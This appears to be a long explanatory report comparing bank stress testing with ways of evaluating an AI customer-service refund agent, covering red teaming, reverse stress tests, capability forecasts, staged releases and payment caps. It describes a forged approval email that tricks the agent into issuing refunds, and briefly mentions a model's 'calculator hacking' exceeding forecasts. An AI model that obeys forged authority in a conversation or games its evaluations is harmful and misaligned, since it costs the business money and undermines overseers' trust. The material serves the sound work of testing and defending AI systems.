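The retailer can test the search program by planting faults in a copy of the agent, such as a wrong return deadline for one product, and counting how many the program finds. If it finds 18 of 20 planted faults but none in the real agent, that is fair evidence that the real agent has no faults of the same kind. If it finds only five of the 20, finding none in the real agent is very weak evidence. The test doesn't cover kinds of fault that nobody planted. For those, the retailer has to rely on the $80,000 ceiling, which holds without any search as long as the payment system and the staff review work.

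## How these tests differ from red teaming

The $80,000 ceiling depends on the payment system and the staff review, so a red team would attack both. It might try to split one large refund into many small ones, or talk a tired employee into skipping a review. Reverse stress testing is similar, but the evaluator looks for conditions that are likely to arise, whereas a red team can use any trick that works.

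| | Backtesting | Scenario analysis | Reverse stress testing | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How close was the forecast to what happened? | What would the system do under these conditions? | What could cause this outcome? | Can anyone make the system fail? |
| Source of inputs | Random sample of real use | Adverse conditions that the evaluator picks | A search that starts from the outcome | Attacks that the team expects to work |
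| Meaning of the result | The forecast did or did not fit that period | The failures to expect if the conditions occur | A route to the outcome, or a limit that rules it out | At least one attack works, or this team found none |
| What it can't show | Whether the forecast will hold when use changes | How likely the conditions are | That the search found every route | How often the failure occurs in use |
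| When to run it | After release, with the forecast fixed beforehand | Before or after release | Before or after release, and for fixed limits even before choosing a model | Whenever the team has access to the system |

### A forged approval email

Suppose the retailer's policy lets store managers approve refunds that break the usual rules. A customer who has missed the return deadline forges an approval email from a manager and pastes it into the chat. The agent can't check who wrote the email, so it treats the email as genuine and issues the refund.

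A backtest could easily miss this failure. The grader reads the same chat, so it may also accept the email and label the refund as permitted. The retailer could then grade 200,000 conversations and count 20 failures, as it forecast, without counting this one.

A red team then tries forged approval emails in 50 conversations and gets a refund in 30 of them. The retailer now knows to search the 200,000 conversations for approval emails. It finds 40 and asks the managers named in them, who say they wrote none. The agent paid in 16 of those 40 cases, which brings the real total to 36 failures, or 18 per 100,000. The forecast had matched the earlier count only because the retailer had used the same grader for both.

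For a scenario analysis, the retailer supposes that someone posts the email on a bargain-hunting forum on a Friday evening, when no manager is available to confirm approvals. It assumes that 400 customers will try the trick by Monday and tests the agent on a few hundred variations of the email. If the agent pays half the time and the average refund is $150, the retailer loses $30,000 over the weekend. The test can't show how likely such a post is.

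The reverse stress test starts from a loss of $100,000 between two staff reviews, which are normally four hours apart. Forged emails to the agent can't cause this loss, even if every one works, because the agent is limited to 100 refunds an hour of up to $200 each. So the retailer looks for ways an attacker could get the limits changed. Staff can raise the hourly limit to 400 during a recall, provided they also review refunds every hour. If a forged email from "head office" persuaded staff to raise the limit but keep the four-hour reviews, the agent could pay out $200 × 400 × 4, or $320,000, before the next review.

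### Why a success rate is not a misbehaviour rate

The red team's emails worked in 60% of attempts, while forged emails caused failures in only 0.008% of real conversations. The first figure is 7,500 times the second, mainly because the red team used a forged email every time and customers used one in only 1 of every 5,000 conversations:

misbehaviour rate from an attack = share of conversations containing the attack × chance that it works

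For real customers this is 0.02% × 40%, or 0.008%. The red team estimated only the attack's chance of success, and its estimate was too high for real customers, perhaps because its forgeries were better than theirs.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that when red teaming finds no failures, this puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless the evaluator can justify an assumption linking the test inputs to real use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts in the sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. They might still resemble what attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

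Success rates are also hard to compare because they depend on how many tries the attacker gets. If a forged email works 10% of the time, a fraudster who opens 20 chats has an 88% chance of getting at least one refund. A retailer that compared last year's 10% per chat with this year's 88% over 20 chats would wrongly conclude that its agent had become much worse.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an unfair comparison between two attacks. A study reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but its own attack had 392 tries per request and the rival had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, without any attack technique. For 83% of the prompts, at least one reply counted as a success. The best of 17 specialised attacks in an earlier study had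 scored 88%, though with a different grader. Some of the prompts were not harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps.

Chouldechova and colleagues do not object to using red teaming to prove that a failure is possible. OpenAI likewise describes deployment simulation as a complement to red teaming. It does not expect its simulations to measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, but a red team can search for such failures directly.

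The methods therefore work best together. The red team discovers the forged email, and monitoring or replay estimates how often customers use it and how often it works. The reverse stress test identifies what would make it cause a ruinous loss. Replay alone would not have revealed the trick before the first customer tried it, because the old conversations would contain no forged emails.

### How repeatable red teaming is

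Two red teams, or the same automated one on two days, may find different weaknesses. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports on 400 automated attacks against an unchanging computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in completely in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs, which is useful for finding many weaknesses but makes any single run a poor guide. One GPT-4o-mini run would miss the complete break-in 44% of the time, while five independent runs would all miss it less than 2% of the time.

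Commercial tools can also give different results on repeated runs. *Agentic Security* (2026) reports that two customers scanned unchanged code twice with the same model and got different numbers of findings. The cause was randomness in how language models select words. If a scan involves 100 such selections and each has a 99% chance of coming out the same way again, two scans have a 37% chance of matching at every step, though scans that differ can still produce the same findings.

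Overall failure rates can vary much less between repeated tests than individual findings do. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) describes an automated red team that attacked three models three times each. Failure rates were consistently above 70%, and the largest standard deviation between repeats was about 5%. This is reassuring for common failures, but variation of that size would obscure a failure rate of 10 per 100,000.

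A repeatable result can also reflect the red team's instructions as much as the system being tested. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports simulations in which changing an automated red team's instructions changed both the attacks it produced and the harms it found. A team told to "get a refund after the deadline" may never try an email to the staff.

A red team that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Kaur compares how often the team would break an unsafe system with how often it would break an acceptable one. Suppose it would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable (90% against 10%), so it is fairly good evidence of safety. If the team would instead break 85% of acceptable systems, a failed attack is only 1.5 times as likely (15% against 10%). The team breaks 90%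 of unsafe systems in both cases, so that rate alone can't be used to tell a useful red team from a nearly useless one.

Kaur also warns against counting every message as a separate test. An expert who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has made one attempt. To estimate the 90% figure, the retailer could plant faults in several copies of the agent and have the team attack them. AI developers routinely build models with known weaknesses for such checks, but Kaur finds that they almost never publish how often their red teams succeed against these models.

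### Attack tests at banks

Financial regulators use both kinds of test because a bank with plenty of capital may still be unable to make payments after a cyberattack. A capital stress test doesn't show whether a criminal could get into a bank's payment system, so regulators also use threat-led penetration testing, in which hired experts imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular institution.

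The UK version, CBEST, dates from 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* sets out four phases:

1. The bank and the regulator agree which important services to test, and the bank hires two kinds of accredited, independent specialists.
2. Threat intelligence specialists work out who might attack the bank and what those attackers could learn about it, then write attack scenarios.
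3. Penetration testers carry out the scenarios. Only a small control group at the bank knows about the test.
4. The bank agrees a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator supervises the repairs.

The secrecy matters because the test covers the bank's staff as well as its software. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) describes weaknesses from 13 assessments, including staff who fell for deceptive messages and helpdesks that did little or nothing to check who was contacting them. The retailer's staff would make the same mistake if they raised the refund limit because of an unchecked email.

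The EU framework, TIBER-EU, is similar. Under EU law, banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) selects must undergo threat-led tests at least every three years. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) says the tests run on live systems and the bank's defenders are not told about them. A bank receives an attestation if the test meets the legal requirements, but the guide stresses learning over passing or failing.

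These tests also borrow from scenario analysis. CBEST scenarios have to be plausible and severe, like the recession in a capital stress test. But the tests don't produce a loss estimate or a probability of attack, so they can't replace the capital test.

A test on a copy of the retailer's agent would show whether the agent accepts a forged email. Only a secret test on the live service would show whether staff notice the resulting refund at the next review. The retailer could use its own test accounts and cards so that no customer loses money.

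### Attackers adapt, but so do markets

A bank that passes a stress test with 10% unemployment doesn't cause unemployment to rise, but a fraudster who learns that the agent now rejects forged emails will try something else. Past attack rates therefore don't limit future ones, especially if attacking becomes cheaper.

Suppose a convincing forged email takes an hour to make, the fraudster values that hour at $30, and each attempt has a 20% chance of winning $100. The expected return is only $20, so the attack isn't worthwhile and the retailer sees no forgeries. If an AI tool cuts the work to one minute, the cost falls to 50 cents and the attack becomes very profitable. The retailer may have seen no forged emails in 200,000 conversations, which by the rule of three puts the rate below 1.5 per 100,000, but that limit applied only while forging was expensive.

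Yong (2026) writes in *When machines attack* that the most advanced AI models already reduce the expertise, time and resources needed for sophisticated cyberattacks. They also help defenders find weaknesses sooner. Business Quarter reports that the Bank of England is updating CBEST to reflect attackers' changing abilities.

Nagaraj and Lee make the same distinction between accidents and attacks. They treat a faulty software update as a random shock, but an attacker chooses the time, target and method. If many shops use the same model, a single successful trick can earn more without costing more to develop, so the shared model becomes a more attractive target. Better detection may also push attackers towards irreversible harms. If the retailer starts checking refunds closely, fraudsters may try to get other customers' addresses instead.

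The contrast with finance is only partial, because markets react too. Banks' forced sales have deepened past crises, and some banks tailored their trades to the Fed's stress scenario. UBS's long run without backtesting exceptions did not limit the size of its later losses.

Still, most sellers in a falling market want to protect themselves, and any damage to a particular bank is a side effect. A fraudster looks for the retailer's weakest point. The retailer can reasonably use past rates to forecast honest customers' behaviour for a month or two, but for fraudsters it should put more weight on what an attack costs, what it could earn and how much the payment limits allow.

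### Whether AI red teams can force changes

A red team's findings achieve little if nobody has to act on them. US bank regulators hold model reviewers to a standard called "effective challenge". In 2011 the Federal Reserve described this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed, and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence.

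This was non-binding guidance, and regulators have since loosened it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 text in April. Reviewers now need suitable expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing and influence to get changes made. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the new text dropped detailed guidance on VaR backtesting and on reviewers' pay and reporting lines. The new text also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The regulators plan to ask banks how they use such systems.

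The 2011 criteria are still a useful check on AI red teams. Competence is probably the easiest to establish, since a developer can measure how often the team finds planted faults. Incentives are more doubtful, because an employee may not want to delay a colleague's release and an outside firm may want another contract. Paying for each failure found encourages effort, but the team may submit 50 versions of the forged email and report nothing about the staff who can raise the refund limit.

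Influence is often the hardest to judge from outside. A red team has it only if someone must respond to its findings and can delay the release or remove a tool. Under CBEST the bank chooses and pays the testers, so their incentives aren't perfect either, but the regulator sees the findings and tracks the repairs. A red team that reports only to the product manager who set the launch date has no regulator doing this.

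## When a new model can do what earlier models could not

A red team can attack only the current agent. If the developer later replaces the agent's language model with a more capable one, the retailer's forecasts, scenarios and attack results will all describe an agent that customers no longer use. The retailer can repeat the tests, but tests designed for the old model may not cover the new model's additional abilities.

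### What the bank methods take for granted

Suppose the retailer's old model handled only text and the new one can also process video. Customers who said a lamp had arrived broken used to wait for a member of staff. Now they can send a clip, and the agent decides whether to refund them. Within a few weeks, fraudsters are sending AI-generated clips of smashed lamps.

Backtesting assumes that the system stays the same until the outcome is known. A bank's VaR forecast covers one day, with the positions fixed at the previous close, but the retailer needs a month to collect 200,000 conversations. According to release dates collected by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in July, at intervals of seven to 12 weeks. If the retailer took every update, it could finish only one or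 two month-long backtests of each model and could never complete the year-long count that bank supervisors use.

The methods also need comparable failures in the past. No old conversation includes a video, so the overlap condition fails and reweighting is impossible. Williams and colleagues argue that replaying a representative sample of conversations largely reduces the coverage problem to simulating enough conversations and auditing them well. This is true as long as people keep asking for the same things. But people usually don't ask a model for things they think it can't do, so another million old conversations would still not include a video of a broken lamp.

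Finally, someone has to see the outcome and record it. A bank's loss appears in its accounts, but the retailer's grader reads only the chat text. There, a customer reports a broken lamp and the agent confirms the damage, so the grader labels the refund as permitted. The failure count stays close to the forecast while the losses grow. The retailer is more likely to notice the fraud from a figure that doesn't depend on the grader, such as its weekly total of refunds for broken goods.

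The payment limits are the exception, since the $80,000 ceiling between staff reviews holds for any model.

### Where a surprise comes from

A capability surprise can occur even when the new model is no more able than the old one. Sometimes the old model had the ability too, but nobody had found the prompts or tools that brought it out. In other cases, the earlier tests measured the ability badly.

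Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, appears to be a real improvement. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that it solved 65.5% of the company's software engineering tasks at the first attempt, compared with 45.3% for the previous best model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mercor had not seen a larger jump between consecutive leading models on this test, and the difference is well outside the margin of error, which is about six points for each score.

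An experiment on web browsers shows why a failed test is harder to interpret than a successful one. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, the published security fixes for Firefox and asked it to work out attacks on versions that had not yet received them. The model broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each, without human help. The same approach failed on Chrome, but Bogaart and colleagues note that better prompting or a stronger model could change that. The Chrome result therefore describes one model with one set of prompts, and an evaluator who concluded that the model can't attack Chrome might be proved wrong by better prompting alone.

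Safeguards can hide an ability in a similar way. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anyone who tested only Fable could easily underestimate what the model can do without the safeguards.

Safeguards can distort ordinary test scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's safeguards refused some test questions or passed them to the older Opus 4.8. In one company's set of ten tests, this happened on about 8% of tasks. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, and others scored the service as a customer would experience it. Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks it attempts but refuses 8% of all tasks. If refusals count as failures, it scores 82.8%. A later version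 that refused nothing could score 90% without being more capable.

Some tests are poor. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four.

The retailer can separate the effect of a new model from that of a better set-up by testing all four combinations. Suppose it asks the agent, in a safe copy of the system, to find a way of paying out more than the $200 cap:

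| Success rate | Old prompts and tools | New prompts and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2% | 30% |
| New model | 5% | 60% |

The new prompts and tools had already raised the old model to 30%, so customers were exposed to much of the risk before the update. A retailer that compared only the top left figure with the bottom right one would miss this and conclude that the new model was 30 times as good at the task. Staff can check the test by reading a sample of the attempts marked as failures to see whether the model refused, ran out of time or found a method the grader didn't recognise.

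### How well trends have predicted ability

Forecasts of ability can be backtested like any others. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 14 points a year from then. The best models without this feature had improved by about six points a year.

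Epoch AI fitted the 14-point trend to 13 record-setting models, the last of them from June 2026, and extended it to the end of the year with a 90% prediction interval. A new leading model should score above the top of that interval about one time in 20. The trend gives about 168 for 9 November 2026, with an interval from 164.4 to 173.9. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that day and scored 174, a score the trend does not reach until about April 2027.

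Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but "just one data point". The forecast and the score also may not have used the same scale. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, almost exactly on the trend for the autumn. By 11 November, Astra's score was 169. Epoch AI had just changed its method, which moved the scores of strong models by about one point on average, and new test results may account for the rest. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar three-point rise, it would have been about 171 on the earlier scale, comfortably within the interval.

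The trend failed much more clearly in late 2024. The older six-point trend gives 134 for December, with an upper limit of 139, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 143. The same line reaches about 138 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. A prediction interval allows for models that scatter around the line, but not for a new technique that changes its slope. The date of the change also depends on the analysis. An earlier Epoch AI study, with data going back to 2021, put it in April 2024, when the trend rose from about eight points a year to about 15.

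For this one index, the forecast was good for Astra, doubtful for Fable 5.2 and bad for o1. The o1 forecast is only a reconstruction, because Epoch AI fitted the older line in 2026, partly to models released after o1. A forecaster in 2024 would have had less data and probably a wider interval.

A single index also does not show differences between subjects. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. A high score does not guarantee good work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

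### How well people have predicted it

In the early 2020s, even skilled forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, who were either specialists or "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened on four questions about AI:

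| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes. But the questions were not independent, because faster general progress in AI would raise every score. The four misses are therefore closer to one large mistake about the pace of AI than four separate ones. The superforecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

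Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. This result covers all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, so it is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend rule.

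A later survey went better. Epoch AI compared the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025 with the results. Most of them worked in AI or had studied it, and they expected rapid progress:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
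| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The first two forecasts were almost exact, and the one for software was too high. The largest error was on cybersecurity. Some respondents had not extrapolated the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

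The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. Nobody could score the forecast for persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework during the year. Evaluators who want to backtest forecasts of dangerous abilities should therefore define outcomes that a developer can't later withdraw.

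People judged models' mathematical ability correctly but underestimated their ability in hacking and weapons. This may be a bad sign, but two misses are too few to establish a pattern.

Forecasts can also go out of date almost immediately. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), participants predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, only 18 minutes short of the median expert's forecast for the end of the year.

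### Whether sudden abilities are real

Part of the difficulty may lie in how tests are scored. In 2022, researchers at Google and elsewhere described "emergent" abilities, which larger language models had but small ones lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the small models' scores. Three Stanford researchers replied in 2023 that many of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of the choice of metric. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement can look sudden.

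Take a fraud that requires 20 correct steps in a row. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole fraud is

chance of success = (accuracy per step)^20

Suppose each new model makes half as many errors per step as the one before:

| Model | Accuracy per step | Whole fraud succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% |
| B | 90% | 12% |
| C | 95% | 36% |
| D | 97.5% | 60% |

An evaluator who recorded only completed frauds would see almost none from model A and then a more than tenfold rise with model B, while one who measured the steps would see steady improvement. A similar effect may explain why AI improved so quickly at the video game Slay the Spire, in which a player has to survive a long series of fights and one defeat ends the attempt. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of attempts at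 the basic difficulty. If an attempt had 20 fights, increasing the chance of surviving each one from 90% to 99.5% would raise the win rate from 12% to 90%.

Claude Fable 5 shows both patterns. Its 20-point lead on Mercor's test was a record, but its score of 162.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index was only half a point above the trend for that day. The comparison with the trend is slightly circular, because Epoch AI included Fable 5 when fitting it. Still, it is clear that an average over many tests can rise steadily while scores on single tests jump.

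The choice of metric makes no difference to the person who loses money. A fraud that fails at step 19 pays nothing, so the rise from 1% to 12% in completed frauds is a real rise in harm. The Stanford argument matters for forecasting, because it implies that evaluators could have predicted some of these jumps by measuring the individual steps. They would have to find the right steps in advance, which is easy for a fraud that the retailer has already seen and hard for one that nobody has invented. Even a smooth metric doesn't remove every surprise. Reasoning models broke the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is about as smooth as such measures get.

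### What developers disclosed in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic announced models with new abilities in 2026. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that Astra was the first model to independently find weaknesses in real software and combine them into attacks. This crossed OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it had slowed development, and it restricted the most advanced version to chosen partners.

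Anthropic says that during testing, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices from scratch and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, in 30 hours.

These abilities are new, but the companies may have expected them. A company that defines a critical threshold has at least considered that a model might cross it, and a list of achievements doesn't show which ones the company expected. To show that a model exceeded expectations, a developer needs to have written them down beforehand. OpenAI did this for misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and reported that calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast. That was a well-documented surprise about the model's behaviour. A developer could test for surprises in ability the same way, by recording before training how likely the model is to complete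 each of a list of dangerous tasks.

### Whether banks have the same problem

A defender of the comparison with finance could say that banks have always faced novelty. Complex mortgage securities had almost no history of losses before 2007, and banks' models failed badly on them. On this view, unexpected capabilities in a new AI model are a familiar kind of problem and not a reason to give up on backtesting and stress scenarios.

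Banks do face the problem too, as the objection says, but in the example they failed to handle it. UBS, for instance, treated the new products like old ones. The crisis supports the rule that regulators use for risks without enough price data. Under that rule, a bank has to assume a severe loss, or even the maximum possible loss, until it has evidence.

That rule is easier to apply to a security than to a language model. A bank decides how much of a new product to buy, and if it buys $100 million of bonds, it can't lose more than $100 million on them. The packaging of the bonds was also new, but the mortgages inside them had a history, and Frame and colleagues found in their work on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac that an updated model of ordinary mortgages would have given a year's warning. When a developer updates a language model, thousands of businesses can receive a new ability on the same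 day without having ordered it, and no contract states the largest possible loss.

The comparison therefore holds up best where the retailer can create conditions like the bank's. It can break a feared fraud into steps it has data on, as a lender can look at the mortgages inside a bond. It can also cap what the agent may pay, so the maximum loss is known. Where a harm has no cap and no steps the retailer has data on, banking experience is useful as a warning but otherwise helps little.

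### Preparing for an ability that nobody has seen

An evaluator can run a scenario that assumes an ability that models don't have yet. The retailer could give a clever employee exactly the agent's tools and permissions and ask them to try to lose $100,000 before the next review. If the employee can do it, the retailer should assume that some future model could too. Because a model could work much faster than a person, the retailer should also give the employee a script that can repeat any action hundreds of times.

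Today's best models are a useful preview of what attackers will be able to do. Mantell and Stewart report that the best freely downloadable model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best restricted models did six or seven months earlier. If that gap persists, the retailer can assume that by mid-2027 any fraudster will be able to use, without safeguards, the hacking skills that only the leading companies' models have now.

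A safety margin means preparing for a model better than the trend predicts. For 1 January 2027, Epoch AI gives a trend value of 170 and an upper limit of 176.4. At the current rate, that difference is five to six months of progress, so an evaluator who plans for the upper limit in January is preparing for a model that the trend predicts for June. This margin would not have been enough for o1. It also applies only to general ability, and Astra's scores for mathematics and software differ by six points, almost the whole margin. The evaluator should therefore add a separate margin for each dangerous ability, and a larger one where past forecasts were too low, as they were for hacking.

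Old results also need an expiry date. The retailer could decide in advance to repeat its tests whenever:

- the developer changes the model or its safeguards
- the agent gets a new tool, a higher limit or more time to work
- someone publishes a better way of prompting the same model
- accuracy on the steps of a known fraud passes a set level
- six months have gone by, because attackers' tools improve even when the agent stays the same

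The retailer can use the formula above to set the per-step accuracy that triggers a retest. If it wants to retest before a 20-step fraud succeeds 10% of the time, the trigger has to be below 89%. Waiting until a model reaches Model B's 90% would be too late. What happens to the release if a retest goes badly is a separate decision.

### Releasing to a few customers first

With a staged release, the retailer gives the new model a small share of its conversations and watches for trouble before giving it the rest. Suppose the new model has a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, and the retailer starts with 20,000. The chance of at least one failure is

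1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%

The result depends heavily on how rare the failure is:

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 20,000 conversations | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2% |

These are the chances that a failure happens, but the retailer also has to notice it. A grader that catches half of such failures lowers the 86% chance to a 63% chance of noticing one, and a grader that reads only text will miss every fake video. The early customers must also resemble the later ones. If the retailer starts with its own staff, it will learn nothing about fraud. Restricting a model to vetted organisations, as Anthropic does with Mythos, limits misuse but has the same drawback, because the people most likely to misuse the model are missing from the trial.

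The length of the test also matters, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refused may not complain for a fortnight. The retailer handles about 6,700 conversations a day, so it could collect 20,000 in three days. Sending a tenth of all conversations to the new model for a month would produce about the same number and leave time for complaints to arrive.

A staged release works well for forbidden refunds. The retailer should expect two failures during the trial, and with the cap they cost at most $400. A full release would lead to about 20 failures in the same month, so a retailer that finds and fixes the fault avoids most of the loss.

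If the failure is that the agent gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner, the 86% chance of seeing it is also an 86% chance that it has already happened to someone. The trial still protects later customers, but not the people in it. If a single failure does all the damage, for example if the agent publishes the whole customer database, the staged release only reduces the chance of disaster that month from near certainty to 86%.

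Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this point. If nobody can intercept an irreversible action, no form of monitoring changes the chance that it eventually happens, which depends only on how often the system attempts it. The proof depends on that condition, which the retailer can sometimes avoid. If the payment system holds each refund for a day, staff can cancel it in that time, but they cannot take back an address that someone has already read.

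They also model attackers and defenders who both keep getting more capable. Detection has to improve whenever the attackers do, whereas removing a dangerous permission keeps working however capable they become. The retailer could set up its order database to send the agent only the town and the first line of its own standard reply about delivery. A more capable model couldn't reveal a street address that the database never sent it, but customers who want to check where a parcel is going would have to wait for a member of staff.

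## What a failed test should lead to

A retailer that sees a bad result before deciding how to respond will be tempted to explain it away, like the manager who wanted to drop seven vague promises from the count of 35. Banks can't do this as easily because their rules set the consequences of a bad result in advance.

### What a bad result costs a bank

Under the Basel Committee's current rules, a bank that uses its own model takes the model's average loss estimate over the past 60 trading days and multiplies it to get its capital requirement for most trading risks. The multiplier depends on the number of exceptions in the past year:

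| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital if the average estimate is $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1.50 | $150 million |
| 5 | 1.70 | $170 million |
| 6 | 1.76 | $176 million |
| 7 | 1.83 | $183 million |
| 8 | 1.88 | $188 million |
| 9 | 1.92 | $192 million |
| 10 or more | 2.00 | $200 million |

On its own, the multiplier is a weak deterrent to under-reporting risk. Suppose a bank with a true estimate of $100 million reports only $75 million. Its capital requirement falls at once from $150 million to $112.5 million. Even if it then has ten exceptions and its multiplier rises to 2, it needs $150 million, the same as if it had reported honestly. This is consistent with what Begley and colleagues found, that banks short of capital under-reported their risk.

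Losing permission to use its own model is a bigger threat to a bank. If a trading desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with the regulators' standard formula, which usually requires more.

The Federal Reserve enforces the US stress test by limiting banks' payouts to shareholders. It adds a year of planned dividends to the fall in a bank's capital ratio under the severe scenario. The bank must hold a buffer of that size, or 2.5% if that is larger, on top of the 4.5% minimum. If the ratio falls by three percentage points and dividends add half a point, the bank needs a ratio of 8%. At 7.5% it could pay out no more than 60% of its recent earnings, and just above 4.5% it could pay out nothing. The largest banks face a further surcharge.

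A supervisor also needs a way to repair what a test exposes. Kathryn Judge's case study for Microsoft explains that by 2009 Congress had given the Treasury $700 billion. The Treasury could use this money to recapitalise any bank that failed to raise enough from investors. Without such a backstop, regulators hesitate to run a public test that might reveal bad news and start a panic.

The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its only alternative to the agent is no chat service, its managers will prefer lenient tests. A less disruptive fallback is to turn off only the refund tool and let the agent keep answering questions about parcels. Staff would then have to handle about 335 refund requests a day in an ordinary month and about 2,700 a day in January. The retailer should arrange that staffing before it runs the test.

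### Why AI harm has no equivalent of capital

Capital can absorb almost any trading loss because both are amounts of money. If a bank adds m dollars of capital, then

further capital needed = capital needed before − m

Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing plays this role for AI agents, for three reasons.

The harms that AI agents cause have no common unit. An agent may overpay one customer, reveal another's address and break a consumer law, and there are no agreed weights for combining these into a single total. Choosing the weights is a value judgement, which is easy to miss when they appear in the calculation only as constants.

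Controls also can't replace one another. A lower refund cap doesn't stop addresses from leaking, and adding reviewers doesn't make a payment reversible. The effects of controls don't add up the way dollars do, either. If one reviewer catches half of 100 errors and a second catches half of the rest, the first removes 50 and the second only 25.

Finally, some harm can't be undone. A bank can replace a lost $1 million from its reserves, but if an AI reveals someone's address to a stranger, there is no equivalent way to reverse the disclosure.

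Nagaraj and Lee therefore replace the single capital figure with the set of all acceptable combinations of controls. For the refund agent, a $200 cap with reviews every four hours and a $400 cap with reviews every two hours both limit the loss between reviews to $80,000, so both belong in the set, but a $400 cap with reviews every four hours does not.

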